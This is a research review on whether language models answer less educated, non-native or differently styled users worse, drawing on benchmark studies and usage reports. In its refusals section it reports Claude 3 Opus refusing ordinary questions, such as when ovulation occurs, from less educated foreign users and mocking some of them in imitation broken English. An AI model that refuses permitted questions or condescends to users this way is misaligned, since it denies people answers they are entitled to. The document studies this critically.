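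Llama's science scores varied a lot with the text of the biography. It got about 90% right for educated Americans when the biographies were doctoral students' descriptions of themselves, but 67% for the educated American from the matched pairs. That difference between highly educated Americans is larger than any gap between education levels in Llama's results. It is therefore hard to agree, for this model and test, with Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who see no systematic difference between human-written and generated biographies.

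Small changes to a biography could affect Claude's accuracy too. The male and female doctoral students differed only in name, but Claude's average on TruthfulQA was about two points lower for the women, nearly as large as the effect of education on the matched American pair. The biographies are also caricatures, which confounds all of these experiments.

TruthfulQA includes 437 "adversarial" questions, which target weaknesses in a model's truthfulness, and 380 others. In the main experiment, GPT-4 and Llama were significantly less accurate for less educated users only on the adversarial questions. This could be because the user's biography made the models more likely to repeat misconceptions they were already prone to. Claude's accuracy dropped by about the same amount on both kinds of question, so its drop needs another explanation.

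### Refusals and condescension

Claude was less accurate for less educated foreign users partly because it refused more of their questions, 10.9% against 3.61% when no biography was given. Neither trait had much effect by itself. The refusal rate was 3.01% for less educated Americans and 3.77% for highly educated foreigners. GPT-4 and Llama didn't refuse less educated foreigners more often. GPT-4 refused 0.03% of their questions, against 0.19% with no biography, and Llama refused 1.83%, against 1.95%.

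The study counts a reply as a refusal if it doesn't endorse one of the options. When given a SciQ question about which type of bomb releases an unusually large share of its energy as heat, Claude answered "nuclear" and explained why if there was no user biography. It told the less educated Russian user that it wasn't comfortable discussing explosives and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. It also declined to tell a less educated user when ovulation usually occurs, saying the question had nothing to do with the user's interest in fishing and cars. Claude refused to discuss other topics with less educated users from Iran or Russia, including drugs, Judaism and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

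These refusals lower the accuracy scores because the researchers divided correct answers by all questions asked. Claude's accuracy for the four less educated users from Iran and China was about 9 points below the control, averaged over both tests. Its refusal rate for less educated foreigners was about 7 points above the control. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover slightly different sets of biographies, but it suggests that much of the drop in accuracy came from refusals rather than wrong answers.

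In the study, Claude used condescending, patronising or mocking language with less educated users 43.74% of the time, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users. The 43.74% appears to be a share of refusals rather than of all replies, because the paper gives it while describing a manual check of refusals, and MIT News also presents it that way. If so, Claude condescended in roughly 5% of its replies to less educated foreigners. This reading is uncertain because the paper's examples of condescension include replies that do give an answer. In one of them, Claude correctly tells Alexei, in imitation Russian English, that "Bar graph is right answer".

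Some of these replies seem to come from the model mistaking the user's biography for a role to play, rather than from contempt. When a question about beating inflation followed the biography of a less educated foreigner, Claude began with a stage direction saying that it was speaking in broken English, then said that people in "my village" did not worry about such complicated matters. Developers often open a prompt by assigning the model a role, and this prompt included no instructions for using the biography. A model playing a man with little schooling would get science questions wrong or decline them, without judging what the user could understand or check. The user would still get a worse answer, and probably an insulting one.

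### The failed replication

Vaugrante and colleagues found no significant gap in accuracy between educated and uneducated users. Compared with no biography, the educated and uneducated biographies each lowered average accuracy by about 1%, and neither drop was significant (p = 0.20 for educated, p = 0.27 for uneducated). They ran their test in the same month that Poole-Dayan and colleagues posted theirs.

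The choice of models cannot fully explain the disagreement, because both studies tested Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B. The difference in tasks is a more plausible explanation. Vaugrante and colleagues used commonsense questions, arithmetic, school science, questions that need several steps of inference, and puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. They did not use TruthfulQA, so their study is a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea in a different setting. A user's biography may matter more when the model has to choose between a fact and a popular belief, as in TruthfulQA, than when it has to work something out. But Claude's accuracy fell most on SciQ, which does not test misconceptions either.

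The answer format also differed, which may matter as much as the difference in tasks. Poole-Dayan and colleagues told the models to give only an answer choice, whereas Vaugrante and colleagues let them write out their reasoning before giving a final answer. In a published example, a user named Leroy Jackson from Memphis, who left school in third grade and likes barbecue and blues, asks which of several states comes first alphabetically. Llama 3-8B replied in Leroy's voice, calling itself "a simple fella from Memphis", but it compared Alabama with Alaska and got the answer right. One example proves little, but it shows that a model can imitate a user's way of speaking and still answer correctly, which might be easier when it has space to reason.

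The two studies may not conflict about Claude. In both sets of biographies, its accuracy for less educated Americans was between 3 and a little over 4 points below the control, a gap too small for Vaugrante and colleagues' test to detect reliably in a single model. Claude's accuracy fell much further for less educated foreigners, but the uneducated user in Vaugrante and colleagues' example is American.

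Llama 3-8B's result is harder to reconcile with those of Vaugrante and colleagues. Its accuracy on SciQ was more than 13 points lower for less educated Americans. A loss that large in one of six models would by itself have lowered the overall average by more than two points, twice the drop that Vaugrante and colleagues observed. Either Llama's loss was specific to SciQ and its answer format, or chance and the other models' results masked part of it in the average. A fairly simple experiment could settle this by giving Llama the SciQ questions with and without letting it reason before answering.

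### Newer models

These results are for GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, which companies have long since replaced with more capable models. There seem to be few published tests of newer models, and they tend to vary something close to education rather than education itself.

*Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this. The researchers used five sets of factual questions, ranging from trivia to graduate-level science, and removed any that looked subjective. For each question, a model wrote descriptions of people who might ask it, at three reading levels. For a question about which university a German biologist attended, the "foundational" reader is a young student who likes learning about famous doctors, and the "advanced" reader is a researcher writing about the history of the field. The researchers tested these descriptions on Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude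 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and told the models to answer objectively and accurately.

Three models and five sets of questions make fifteen comparisons between advanced and foundational readers. Three of them were significant, all in favour of the advanced reader:

| Model and test | No description | Advanced reader | Foundational reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 12.2 | 10.2 | 8.1 |
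| Claude 3 Sonnet, biomedical research (PubMedQA) | 40.2 | 40.8 | 31.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, graduate-level science (GPQA) | 54.7 | 53.8 | 48.5 |

The other twelve comparisons, including all of those for Claude 3.5 Haiku, showed no significant difference. On trivia, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 92.6% right for advanced readers and 92.5% for foundational ones. An advanced description can also contain a hint. For example, the one about the biologist mentions research in mid-20th-century Germany, which might help a model identify the right university.

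Akpinar and colleagues also varied the user's authority, comparing, for example, a high school student preparing a science fair project with a historian who has written books on the subject. Four of the fifteen comparisons between the highest and lowest levels were significant, all of them in Claude 3 Sonnet. The model scored nearly 5 points higher for the expert on graduate-level science, but between 2 and 5 points higher for the student on the other three tests. This is evidence against the idea that models reliably give their best answers to users with the best credentials.

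The relevance of the user's description to the question had a much larger effect than either trait. When the researchers drew descriptions at random, so that a professional swimmer might ask who invented the hovercraft, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy on trivia fell from 88% to 60%. It sometimes refused to answer because the question seemed unrelated to the user's background. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy hardly changed on trivia but fell 9 points on biomedical questions.

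This bears on the older study, because a neuroscientist is more likely than a village mechanic to ask about biology. Claude 3 Opus gave this reason when it declined to answer the question about ovulation. Some of the drop in accuracy that seems to come from little schooling may therefore come from asking about something that doesn't fit the user's biography. This is unlikely to explain all of it, since Claude's accuracy still differed when two users had the same hobbies. Akpinar and colleagues found that confusion about roles, the other alternative explanation, was less common. In their sample of 2,000 questions where an unrelated description changed whether the answer was correct, a model took on the user's identity in 35 cases and remarked on the mismatch in 565.

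A larger test from November 2025 included education but did not isolate its effect. For *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, using 100 biographies that also varied in age, sex, occupation and other traits. They measured how similar the replies were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. The models scored between 0.67 and 0.91, with Grok-4 the most consistent. A low score means that different people received different facts, all of which could be true, so the test cannot show who got less accurate answers.

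The most recent evidence concerns medical expertise. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) sent questions about quitting smoking to six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3, in April and May 2026. The users were novices, informed laypeople or self-described experts of four different ages. For example, a 40-year-old novice was an office manager with no medical background, and the expert of the same age was a lung specialist who secretly smoked. A program checked each reply for seven kinds of information, such as nicotine replacement, prescription drugs and withdrawal symptoms.

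Five of the six models gave experts fewer facts than novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference, giving experts an average of 2.7 of the seven facts and novices 4.2. In one reply to the lung specialist, it dwelt on the shame that doctors who smoke can feel and covered only two of the seven. GPT-5.5 was the exception, giving experts 4.9 facts and novices 4.7. The models may have left out facts because experts would probably know them already. That could be reasonable tailoring, but Yousefi and colleagues point out that a doctor can know a drug exists without ever having considered taking it.

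All six models were also more likely to direct novices than experts to a doctor or other authority. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 69% of replies to novices and 26% of replies to experts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 14% and 3%. Yousefi and colleagues describe this as sending the user elsewhere instead of answering, but their program only looked for phrases such as "talk to your doctor", so a reply that answered the question in full could still count. Seeing a doctor is also good advice for many novices.

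These results don't test whether accuracy varies with education, because a novice in medicine may have a doctorate in history and the program counted facts without checking for errors. The users also differed in occupation and smoking history, and no control prompt omitted the user description. The results do show that the direction of a difference can depend on the measure, even within the same replies. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026) found a related difference by income, with models giving simpler explanations to students from low-income backgrounds.

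Yousefi and colleagues also tried to reduce these differences by adding a system message that required the same core medical facts for every user, whatever their apparent age or expertise, but left tone and vocabulary free. The gap in facts between novices and experts narrowed in three of the five models that had favoured novices. The gap in redirections narrowed in all six, and in Gemini 2.5 Flash it fell from 43 percentage points to 3. At least some of the difference was therefore a default that a developer could change with a short instruction. However, the same message also made Grok 4.3 cut its replies by about half and mention fewer facts overall.

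## Does the way a person writes change how good the answer is?

The users in those experiments described themselves. If writing style alone changed the quality of answers, the gap would affect far more conversations, and people could not avoid it by not mentioning their education.

Bad writing can set the register of the reply, lower any estimate the model makes of the writer's ability, or make the request harder to understand. Most experiments on style measure the difference in answer quality without separating these causes.

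### Fluency in English

*Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, September 2026) tested which features of non-native English affect the answer. The study started from real chatbot requests and kept those about writing, such as drafting an email, editing a text or inventing a story. A language model, Qwen3-32B, then translated the Chinese requests into English while imitating a writer of a given skill level.

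The skill levels came from a rubric for marking essays by learners of English. It has five dimensions: content (how relevant and developed the ideas are), organization, vocabulary, language use (grammar and sentence construction) and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and capitals). Each is scored from 1 (very poor) to 4 (excellent). Some translations had the same level on every dimension, while others mixed levels at random, so a prompt could combine excellent vocabulary with very poor spelling. The resulting dataset, FABLE, contains 190,911 English prompts.

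One request is for a reply to a friend's email. The least fluent version begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate", while a more fluent one uses the phrases "Chinese cuisine" and "inquiring about relevant information". Both versions call for an introduction, one recommended dish with reasons, and about 120 words. Human raters scored 100 translations on how well they preserved the original meaning, and the average was 4.13 out of 5.

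Zhou and colleagues sent 5,000 of the prompts to 34 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They ranged from under one billion to 70 billion parameters and included recent models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8-27B, but none of the leading closed models. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5. It read a clean reference translation instead of the prompt the model had received, so it judged every answer against the same request.

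The models hardly ever copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their answers, but a prompt that scored one point higher on a dimension tended to get an answer that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. Content and mechanics mattered more than vocabulary and language use. Zhou and colleagues left organization out of this calculation because it overlapped too much with the other dimensions to estimate separately.

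The weakest and strongest prompts are three points apart, so a single dimension accounts for between 0.12 and 0.42 points of answer quality. Someone whose English is poor in every respect would lose more. If one of the four dimensions is worth 0.04 per point, another 0.14, and the other two lie somewhere in between, the total difference from bottom to top is between

3 × (0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.14) ≈ 0.8 and 3 × (0.04 + 0.14 + 0.14 + 0.14) ≈ 1.4

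points. On the judge's scale, one point separates an "average" answer from a "good" one. This sum assumes that the effects add up and stay the same at every level, which nobody has checked, and few people are at the bottom of all four scales. Zhou and colleagues offer another comparison: a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. By that standard, going from the worst to the best level on the most influential dimension is worth a hundredfold increase in model size, although this also suggests that size matters rather little for everyday writing tasks.

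The reliability of these figures depends on the judge. On a sample of 100 answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the average of two human raters, so the judge's ranking accounted for about 30% of the variation in the human one. That makes it a poor guide to any single answer. Random errors should largely average out over 170,000 answers, but a bias toward ornate vocabulary, like other judges' bias toward length, could create part of the gap, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. Zhou and colleagues report how well the judge agreed with people overall, but not whether it was harsher than people on answers to weak prompts.

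Content is also hard to count as style, because the instruction for its lowest level specified ideas that are "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate", which changes the request itself. Mechanics is closer to a pure style cue, and its effect held up when Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meanings, this time on three models. In that comparison, organization made almost no difference, and requests with better grammar got slightly worse answers.

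### Answers that copy the user's style

Those three models also gave answers that scored higher on writing quality when the prompt had better organization and vocabulary. Someone who asks for an email because their English is weak may therefore get one that is spelled perfectly but has a plainer vocabulary and a looser structure than the one a fluent writer would get.

Native speakers may be affected too. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compared requests worded in ways more typical of women with requests worded in ways more typical of men. Models wrote emails and job applications with simpler words and a lower reading level for the first group, and more formal text for the second. Models also mirror users outside experiments. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) studied real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and found that the models adapted to their users' style far more than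 people usually adapt to each other's. Usage data also show a match between the education levels of prompts and replies.

Whether mirroring a user's writing style does harm depends on who will read the text. Explaining a ferritin result in plain words may suit the person who asked, since they are also the reader. But an employer reads a job application, and the applicant's own way of writing doesn't show what will impress an employer.

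### Typing errors and terse messages

The way a person writes can matter more when the task has one right solution. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that adding filler words to test questions hardly affected accuracy, but adding typing errors did. With typing errors, models with around 70 billion parameters lost 13 percentage points on school mathematics problems but were stable on yes/no questions about a passage, perhaps because a passage repeats its key facts and a mathematics problem usually doesn't. GPT-5.4 lost more from keyboard errors when it reasoned before answering (14.7 points) than when it did not (about 9).

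Models differ a lot in how much typing errors affect them. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested how well 28 reasonably competent models could work out what a user wanted from a short message. Typing errors lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 1.3 points and the other models' scores by between 6.9 and 26. Its predecessor, Qwen2-7B, was the most accurate model on clean text but lost nearly nine times as much. The comparison used one random set of errors on 500 messages, so the exact figures could shift. Random errors may also be harder to read than the ones people make, such as "feritin" for "ferritin", where the word is still recognisable.

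People who write tersely to a chatbot aren't necessarily less able or less informative. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) compared messages that Amazon customers sent to human agents with messages sent to chatbots. A model judge rated the messages to humans 14.5% higher for politeness and 5.3% higher for grammar, but its ratings showed no significant difference in how much useful information the messages contained. A system that treats terse writing as a sign of low ability would therefore misjudge many people who just don't bother with courtesies when talking to a machine.

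Zhang and Yu then trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on 13,000 messages to human agents and tested whether it could identify what 1,357 chatbot users wanted. Adding terse and formal rewrites of the training messages improved its accuracy by 2.9%. The larger training set may have contributed to this gain along with the variety of styles, but training on only the terse or only the formal rewrites reduced accuracy. In a separate test, they kept the original training and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet polish the users' messages before the model saw them. Accuracy fell by 1.9%, possibly because the polishing removed hints about what the user wanted. They measured whether the model understood the request, not how good its answer was, but the drop suggests that more formal wording doesn't always help.

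### How patients describe their symptoms

The harm from a style effect is easier to see with medical questions. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (*The Medium is the Message*, 2025) took 61 cases of cancer patients with questions and 147 health questions from Reddit, then altered the writing in ways meant to leave the medical facts unchanged. They tested GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. For each reply, they recorded whether the model advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a further resource such as a test.

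To allow for chance, the researchers subtracted the rate at which the advice changed when they merely sent the unaltered message again. These are the remaining differences, in percentage points, for advice about managing at home:

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed towards less care | Wrongly changed towards less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
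| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

The last column covers only the cases for which clinicians had supplied a correct answer, so its values can be higher than those in the column before it. Typing errors made the advice less stable but did not clearly push it in one direction. Dramatic language had a larger effect and wrongly steered some patients towards staying at home. A small Llama model wrote the uncertain and dramatic versions, and the dramatic ones were also 17 or 18 words longer on average, so they differed in more than tone.

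A second experiment used 1,333 cases, mostly from medical examinations, and asked for a diagnosis. Typing errors lowered accuracy by about 7 points, whether the model read a written case or questioned a simulated patient over several turns. Almost every other change had a similar effect. In the written cases, extra spaces lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, capital letters by 8.0 and swapping the patient's gender by 7.7. Extra spaces are very weak evidence of someone's education. If they lower accuracy as much as misspellings do, it is more likely that the models are brittle than that they give worse answers because a patient seems less educated. Gourabathina and colleagues take much the same view and do not claim that a particular change will reliably make answers worse.

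*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) finds that models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when only the writing style or the patient's gender changed. Some sensitivity to style could be reasonable, since doctors might also respond to a patient's tone.

*Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, July 2026), a larger study, found a loss of similar size when the whole story was told differently. The researchers had a model retell 1,000 examination cases in three voices: a clinician's, that of a patient preoccupied with money and work, and that of a patient who speaks of family and tradition and uses bodily metaphors. Twelve open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters chose the right answer 63.5% of the time for the clinician's voice, 54.6% for the first patient's and 53.1% for the second patient's. Every model did worse with the patients' voices, and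 the gap was not noticeably smaller for the larger models.

In the clinical version of one case, the patient has no hallucinations. In the patient's version, this becomes "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there". With the clinical wording, 8 of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease, a form of dementia. With the patient's wording, 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically involves visual hallucinations, apparently because they mistook the denial for a symptom.

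The retellings differed in more than voice. The patients' versions were over twice as long, often added details such as a home remedy, and gave the patient's age as a number only half the time. Singh and colleagues found that length and added details made no measurable difference, and that the gap was still 8.5 points when every version stated the age. It was 6.8 points on 84 questions where the patient's account happened to include the whole original case word for word. They do not attribute the gap to voice alone, because the model that wrote the patients' versions ran at a higher temperature and wrote in the first person.

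Telling the models to ignore how the patient spoke removed only 14% of the gap, and it did so by making answers to the clinical versions worse. When the same model first rewrote the patient's account as a clinical case and then answered from the rewrite, the gap roughly halved and accuracy for the patients' voices rose by 3.9 points. The models could evidently answer some questions correctly that they got wrong in the patient's own words. But the rewriting was not safe, since 34% of the rewritten patient accounts stated an age that the patient had not given, typically eight years off.

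Rewriting hurt performance in Zhang and Yu's experiment but improved it here. This may be because a customer's short message is already clear, so rewriting it adds little and may remove something useful, whereas a long personal story makes the facts that decide a diagnosis hard to pick out.

### Dialect

Dialect is a style cue unrelated to ability. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that small or older models, including GPT-4o mini, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, were less accurate on average when researchers converted multiple-choice questions from standard American English into other dialects. On questions a model had answered correctly in standard English, converting to Singaporean or African American English lowered accuracy by 5 to 16 points on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, and by 7 to 20 points on MMLU.

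Those ranges overstate the effect of dialect because they cover only questions that the model had answered correctly in standard English. A model gets some questions right by luck, so its accuracy on these would tend to fall on a second attempt even if the dialect stayed the same. The drops across all questions were smaller.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports results in the opposite direction. Users who wrote "I am Black" faced five times the odds of a refusal, but writing questions in African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, reduced refusals to almost none. Of the three groups compared, Singlish questions got the best answers on all three measures. These measures included refusals and similarity to a Wikipedia text, but not whether the model chose the correct option, so both studies could be right. A dialect might make a model more likely to answer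 and also more likely to get an exam question wrong. Tonneau and colleagues likewise found for race that the way a prompt signals an identity can matter more than the identity itself.

### Politeness

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025), a small study that made news, suggested that GPT-4o answers more accurately when the prompt is rude. Dobariya and Kumar wrote each of 50 questions in five tones. GPT-4o got 84.8% right when the prompt was very rude and 80.8% when it was very polite, a difference equivalent to two of the 50 answers.

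In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara (2026) tested five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, with 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish. Polite prompts improved average response quality by up to 11% and rude ones lowered it, but neither effect held across all the languages and models. They scored quality, not just accuracy, so their results don't strictly contradict those of Dobariya and Kumar. Still, there is no good case for being rude to a chatbot, and little reason to expect better answers from being polite.

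### Requests in the voice of different users

The study with the most current models, *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), tests agents that operate a web browser on someone's behalf. It has 74 tasks, such as comparing products, booking a stay or sending a job offer. Each task has an original instruction and four rewritten requests, which GPT-5.6-terra wrote while playing a domain expert, an older adult, a young adult and a practical user with a deadline. GPT-5.6-terra also answered any questions the agent asked. The agent saw only this conversation.

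Averaged over nine models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the agents met this share of each task's requirements:

| Who made the request | Task completion |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | 68.9% |
| Expert | 50.4% |
| Practical user | 44.5% |
| Young adult | 41.4% |
| Older adult | 40.2% |

All nine models did worse for every group than with the original instruction, and of the four groups, all nine did best for experts. But even for experts, scores fell by 18.5 points, about three quarters of the average loss. Most of the drop therefore came from replacing the original instruction, rather than from how expert the replacement sounded.

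The original instruction describes the outcome that the checker tests for, often down to the website, so it is not a neutral control prompt. Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6-terra to write a new request without closely paraphrasing the instruction. The model could leave out whatever the simulated user wouldn't think to mention, and bring in the user's budget, schedule or health. One older user asked for a gym nearby instead of naming the three businesses in the instruction. The agent found a gym and the user was satisfied, but the agent failed every requirement.

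Li and colleagues examined how far such changes explain the 1,230 cases in which an agent did worse on a rewritten request than on the original. In 17.1% of these cases, the agent missed only requirements that the user had never mentioned. In another 11.2%, it stopped before the final step because the user had asked to see a draft or review the result first, which the checker counted as a failure. So at least 28.3% of the cases reflect a change in the request more than a worse response. In 59.9%, the agent attempted what the user had asked for but got some of it wrong.

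Not all of that larger share is due to wording. The agents' behaviour varies from run to run, so some of the cases selected for scoring lower did so by chance. In some of these cases, the user had also left out requirements. The sorting is uncertain too, because it relied on GPT-5.6-terra to decide what the user had mentioned. Two human annotators agreed with it only modestly after correcting for chance (kappa of 0.47 and 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement).

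The ten-point difference between experts and older adults is the closest the study comes to showing a quality gap between users, but it reflects what users wrote as well as how they wrote it. Omitted requirements accounted for 22.9% of the older users' losses and 6.2% of the experts'. Experts more often asked to check the work first, which accounted for 20.2% of their losses. This caution may help explain why, on 14 professional tasks, experts had the lowest completion rate of any group, 35.7% compared with 45.2% for older adults. The groups also differ in age, income, seniority and education, so the gap cannot be attributed to any one of these.

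Two follow-up experiments with GPT-6 Astra tested whether the agent merely lacked information about its user. When Li and colleagues showed it the user's profile, it wrote longer answers for experts and shorter ones for older adults. Completion of older adults' information tasks fell by a further 7 points, and their simulated satisfaction did not rise. When the agent had to ask at least one question before acting, completion of the rewritten requests barely changed, from 43.4% to 42.1%. A question helps only if it asks about something the user forgot to say, and just 24% of the agents' questions in the main experiment did so.

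## Do users who put in more effort get better answers?

Users can choose how carefully to write a request and how long to keep asking, but they can't easily change their schooling or first language. If more effort led to better answers, users who get worse answers because of their spelling or background could make up some of the difference.

The effect of effort is hard to isolate because users who put in more effort usually also give more information, as the careful writer did by including symptoms and an earlier ferritin result. The FABLE experiment has the same ambiguity, since its prompts with better-developed content also made clearer requests. Studies need to test whether signs of effort improve the answer more than the added information alone would.

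### Prompts and replies at the same reading level

*Economic primitives* (Anthropic, January 2026) used Claude to analyse one million conversations from November 2025. Claude estimated how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand the user's prompts and, separately, the replies. Anthropic then averaged each estimate by country and by US state. The two averages had a correlation of 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 US states, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Anthropic concluded that Claude can respond in a highly sophisticated way but "tends to do so only when users input sophisticated prompts".

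That conclusion is about how Claude treats individual users, but the correlations compare averages for whole places. Averages can match perfectly even if the model adapts to nobody. Suppose people use a model for only two things, recipes and statistics. Recipe chats score 8 years on both sides and statistics chats score 16, whoever is asking. Three countries use the model in different proportions:

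| Country | Recipe chats | Statistics chats | Average prompt | Average reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 25% | 10 years | 10 years |
| B | 50% | 50% | 12 years | 12 years |
| C | 25% | 75% | 14 years | 14 years |

The correlation across these countries is exactly 1, and it comes entirely from what people ask about. It would stay at 1 even if recipe prompts within each country ranged from 5 to 11 years, as long as they averaged 8 and every reply to them was at 8. The replies would then not reflect large differences between individual writers.

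Real conversations show a similar split by subject. In Anthropic's January data, both prompts and replies averaged about 13.8 years of education for software development, and between 9.1 and 9.4 for managing everyday life. Claude use also varies by country, with more coursework in poorer countries and more personal use in richer ones. Differences in subject could therefore produce much of the correlation, though the published figures don't show how much.

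Another problem is that Claude makes both estimates. If a technical topic leads it to overestimate the difficulty of the prompt, it will probably overestimate the difficulty of the reply too, which would make the two look more alike than they are. Anthropic compared the classifiers with a human researcher's judgments on a small set of transcripts and says the estimates are directionally right but not exact. The estimates for prompts were also higher for occupations in which a larger share of workers had a degree. This suggests that they measure something real, but it doesn't rule out the same error in both estimates.

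A newer report in the same series, from June, comes closer to individual users by comparing conversations rather than countries. Anthropic (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between the reading levels of prompts and replies. Subject still affects this result, because prompts for academic papers averaged more than 16 years and prompts for recipes fewer than 10. Some matches are also close to automatic. Someone who pastes in a draft blog post for editing will get back much the same text, and the average gap between prompt and reply for blog posts was only 0.1 years. Comparing recipe requests with each other would better test whether Claude adapts to the writer.

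In the June data, Claude's replies were harder to read than the prompts in almost every category, by about a year on average, so Claude doesn't simply copy the user's level. The gap was widest where users described something they wanted built, at 2.6 years for images and graphics and 1.9 for games. Anthropic suggests the gap is partly because people type tersely and Claude answers in polished prose.

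A reply at a higher reading level is not necessarily better. In the January data, Claude's success rate, by its own assessment, was 78% in conversations about everyday life but 61% in those about software development. It was also slightly lower for college-level tasks (66%) than for tasks that required less than a high-school education (70%). People who write sophisticated prompts probably bring harder problems, so these figures don't show that Claude serves them worse.

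### Experienced users

*Learning curves*, Anthropic's March report (Anthropic, 2026), measures whether conversations succeed, which is closer to quality. It compares people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users, using conversations from one week in February 2026. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. These users were also more likely to refine their work over several exchanges and less likely to hand over a task with little discussion, so experience and effort seem to go together.

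The gap might arise because experienced users bring tasks that Claude does well. To allow for this, Anthropic compared the two groups within the same narrow task, such as financial analysis of specific companies, and then combined the comparisons. The gap shrank to about 3 points. When Anthropic also controlled for which model people used, which country they were in, and whether the conversation was for work, coursework or personal use, the gap rose to about 4. A gap can grow when a control accounts for something that had lowered experienced users' results, such as a tendency to use Claude for harder kinds of work.

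These controls rule out the simplest explanations, but they don't make the two groups alike. One user's financial analysis may be far harder than another's, even though both count as the same task. The groups also contain different people. For example, Anthropic notes that early adopters may be computer programmers, and a programmer may have written precise requests from the first day.

Anthropic also acknowledges that its data include only people who are still using Claude. This alone could produce the whole gap. Imagine 100 new users, of whom half succeed in 55% of their conversations and half in 75%, for an average of 65%. Nobody improves, but people who get poor results are more likely to give up. After six months, 10 of the first group and 30 of the second remain. Their average is 70%, 5 points higher than the average for the original 100.

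Claude itself judges whether the conversation succeeded. Experienced users may state their goals more clearly, which would make it easier for Claude to tell whether it had met them. But if someone accepts a wrong answer without complaint, the transcript may still look successful. Long-standing accounts may also have more stored memory, which would give the model background that a new user would have to type out.

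If experience does improve results, the most likely reason is that people learn to ask better questions, which Anthropic offers as one possible explanation. That would be useful to anyone who teaches people to use these tools, but it wouldn't show that the model gives experienced people better answers to the same questions. A model normally has no direct information about when someone opened their account.

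Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. It reports that Claude did more work per instruction when users brought more subject expertise to a session. However, experts may give instructions that call for more work, and the amount of work is a poor measure of its quality.

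### Prompt length and judged quality

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, looked for features of prompts that go with better answers. They took 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which four models answered each prompt and GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 10. For each prompt, they compared the average of the four scores with 55 features of the prompt's language.

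Vocabulary variety had a correlation of 0.257 with the average score, one of the strongest positive relationships in the data, but the measure of variety depends heavily on message length. It is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. "What does a ferritin of 12 mean?" has seven words, all different, so its ratio is 1. A careful message of 200 words has to repeat words such as "the" and "my", so it might contain 120 different words and count as having the poorer vocabulary, with a ratio of 0.6.

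Longer prompts also got lower scores, with a correlation of −0.270. Short prompts therefore tended to have both a high ratio and good answers, which made vocabulary look important. When Zhang and colleagues controlled for the number of words, the correlation for vocabulary fell from 0.257 to 0.024. The same control reduced it from 0.150 to −0.017 in a second dataset of 2,000 prompts with human ratings of the answers.

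In the data scored by GPT-4, a few correlations remained after the control. Prompts with many numerals, unusual technical terms or formatting marks still tended to get lower-scored answers, with correlations between −0.136 and −0.197. In the human-rated data, only the correlation for numerals remained. These features probably indicate difficult requests, such as calculations and code, more than any kind of user.

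In these data, longer prompts tend to get worse answers. This doesn't mean that people should keep their prompts short, because word count is a crude measure of effort and a long prompt often contains a long task, such as a document to analyse or a program to fix. Extra detail could help or hurt, since it gives a model more to get wrong but may also make the request look harder, and some models spend more computation on prompts that look harder. Zhang and colleagues present their results as associations and do not claim that any feature improves an answer.

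### Telling a model to try hard

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) kept the tasks fixed and changed only the wording around them. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The models wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese passages into English. Every prompt described the task as a competition in which a winning entry would fund healthcare at a children's hospital. One version of the prompt also ended with an appeal stressing the importance of the competition and the need to perform well.

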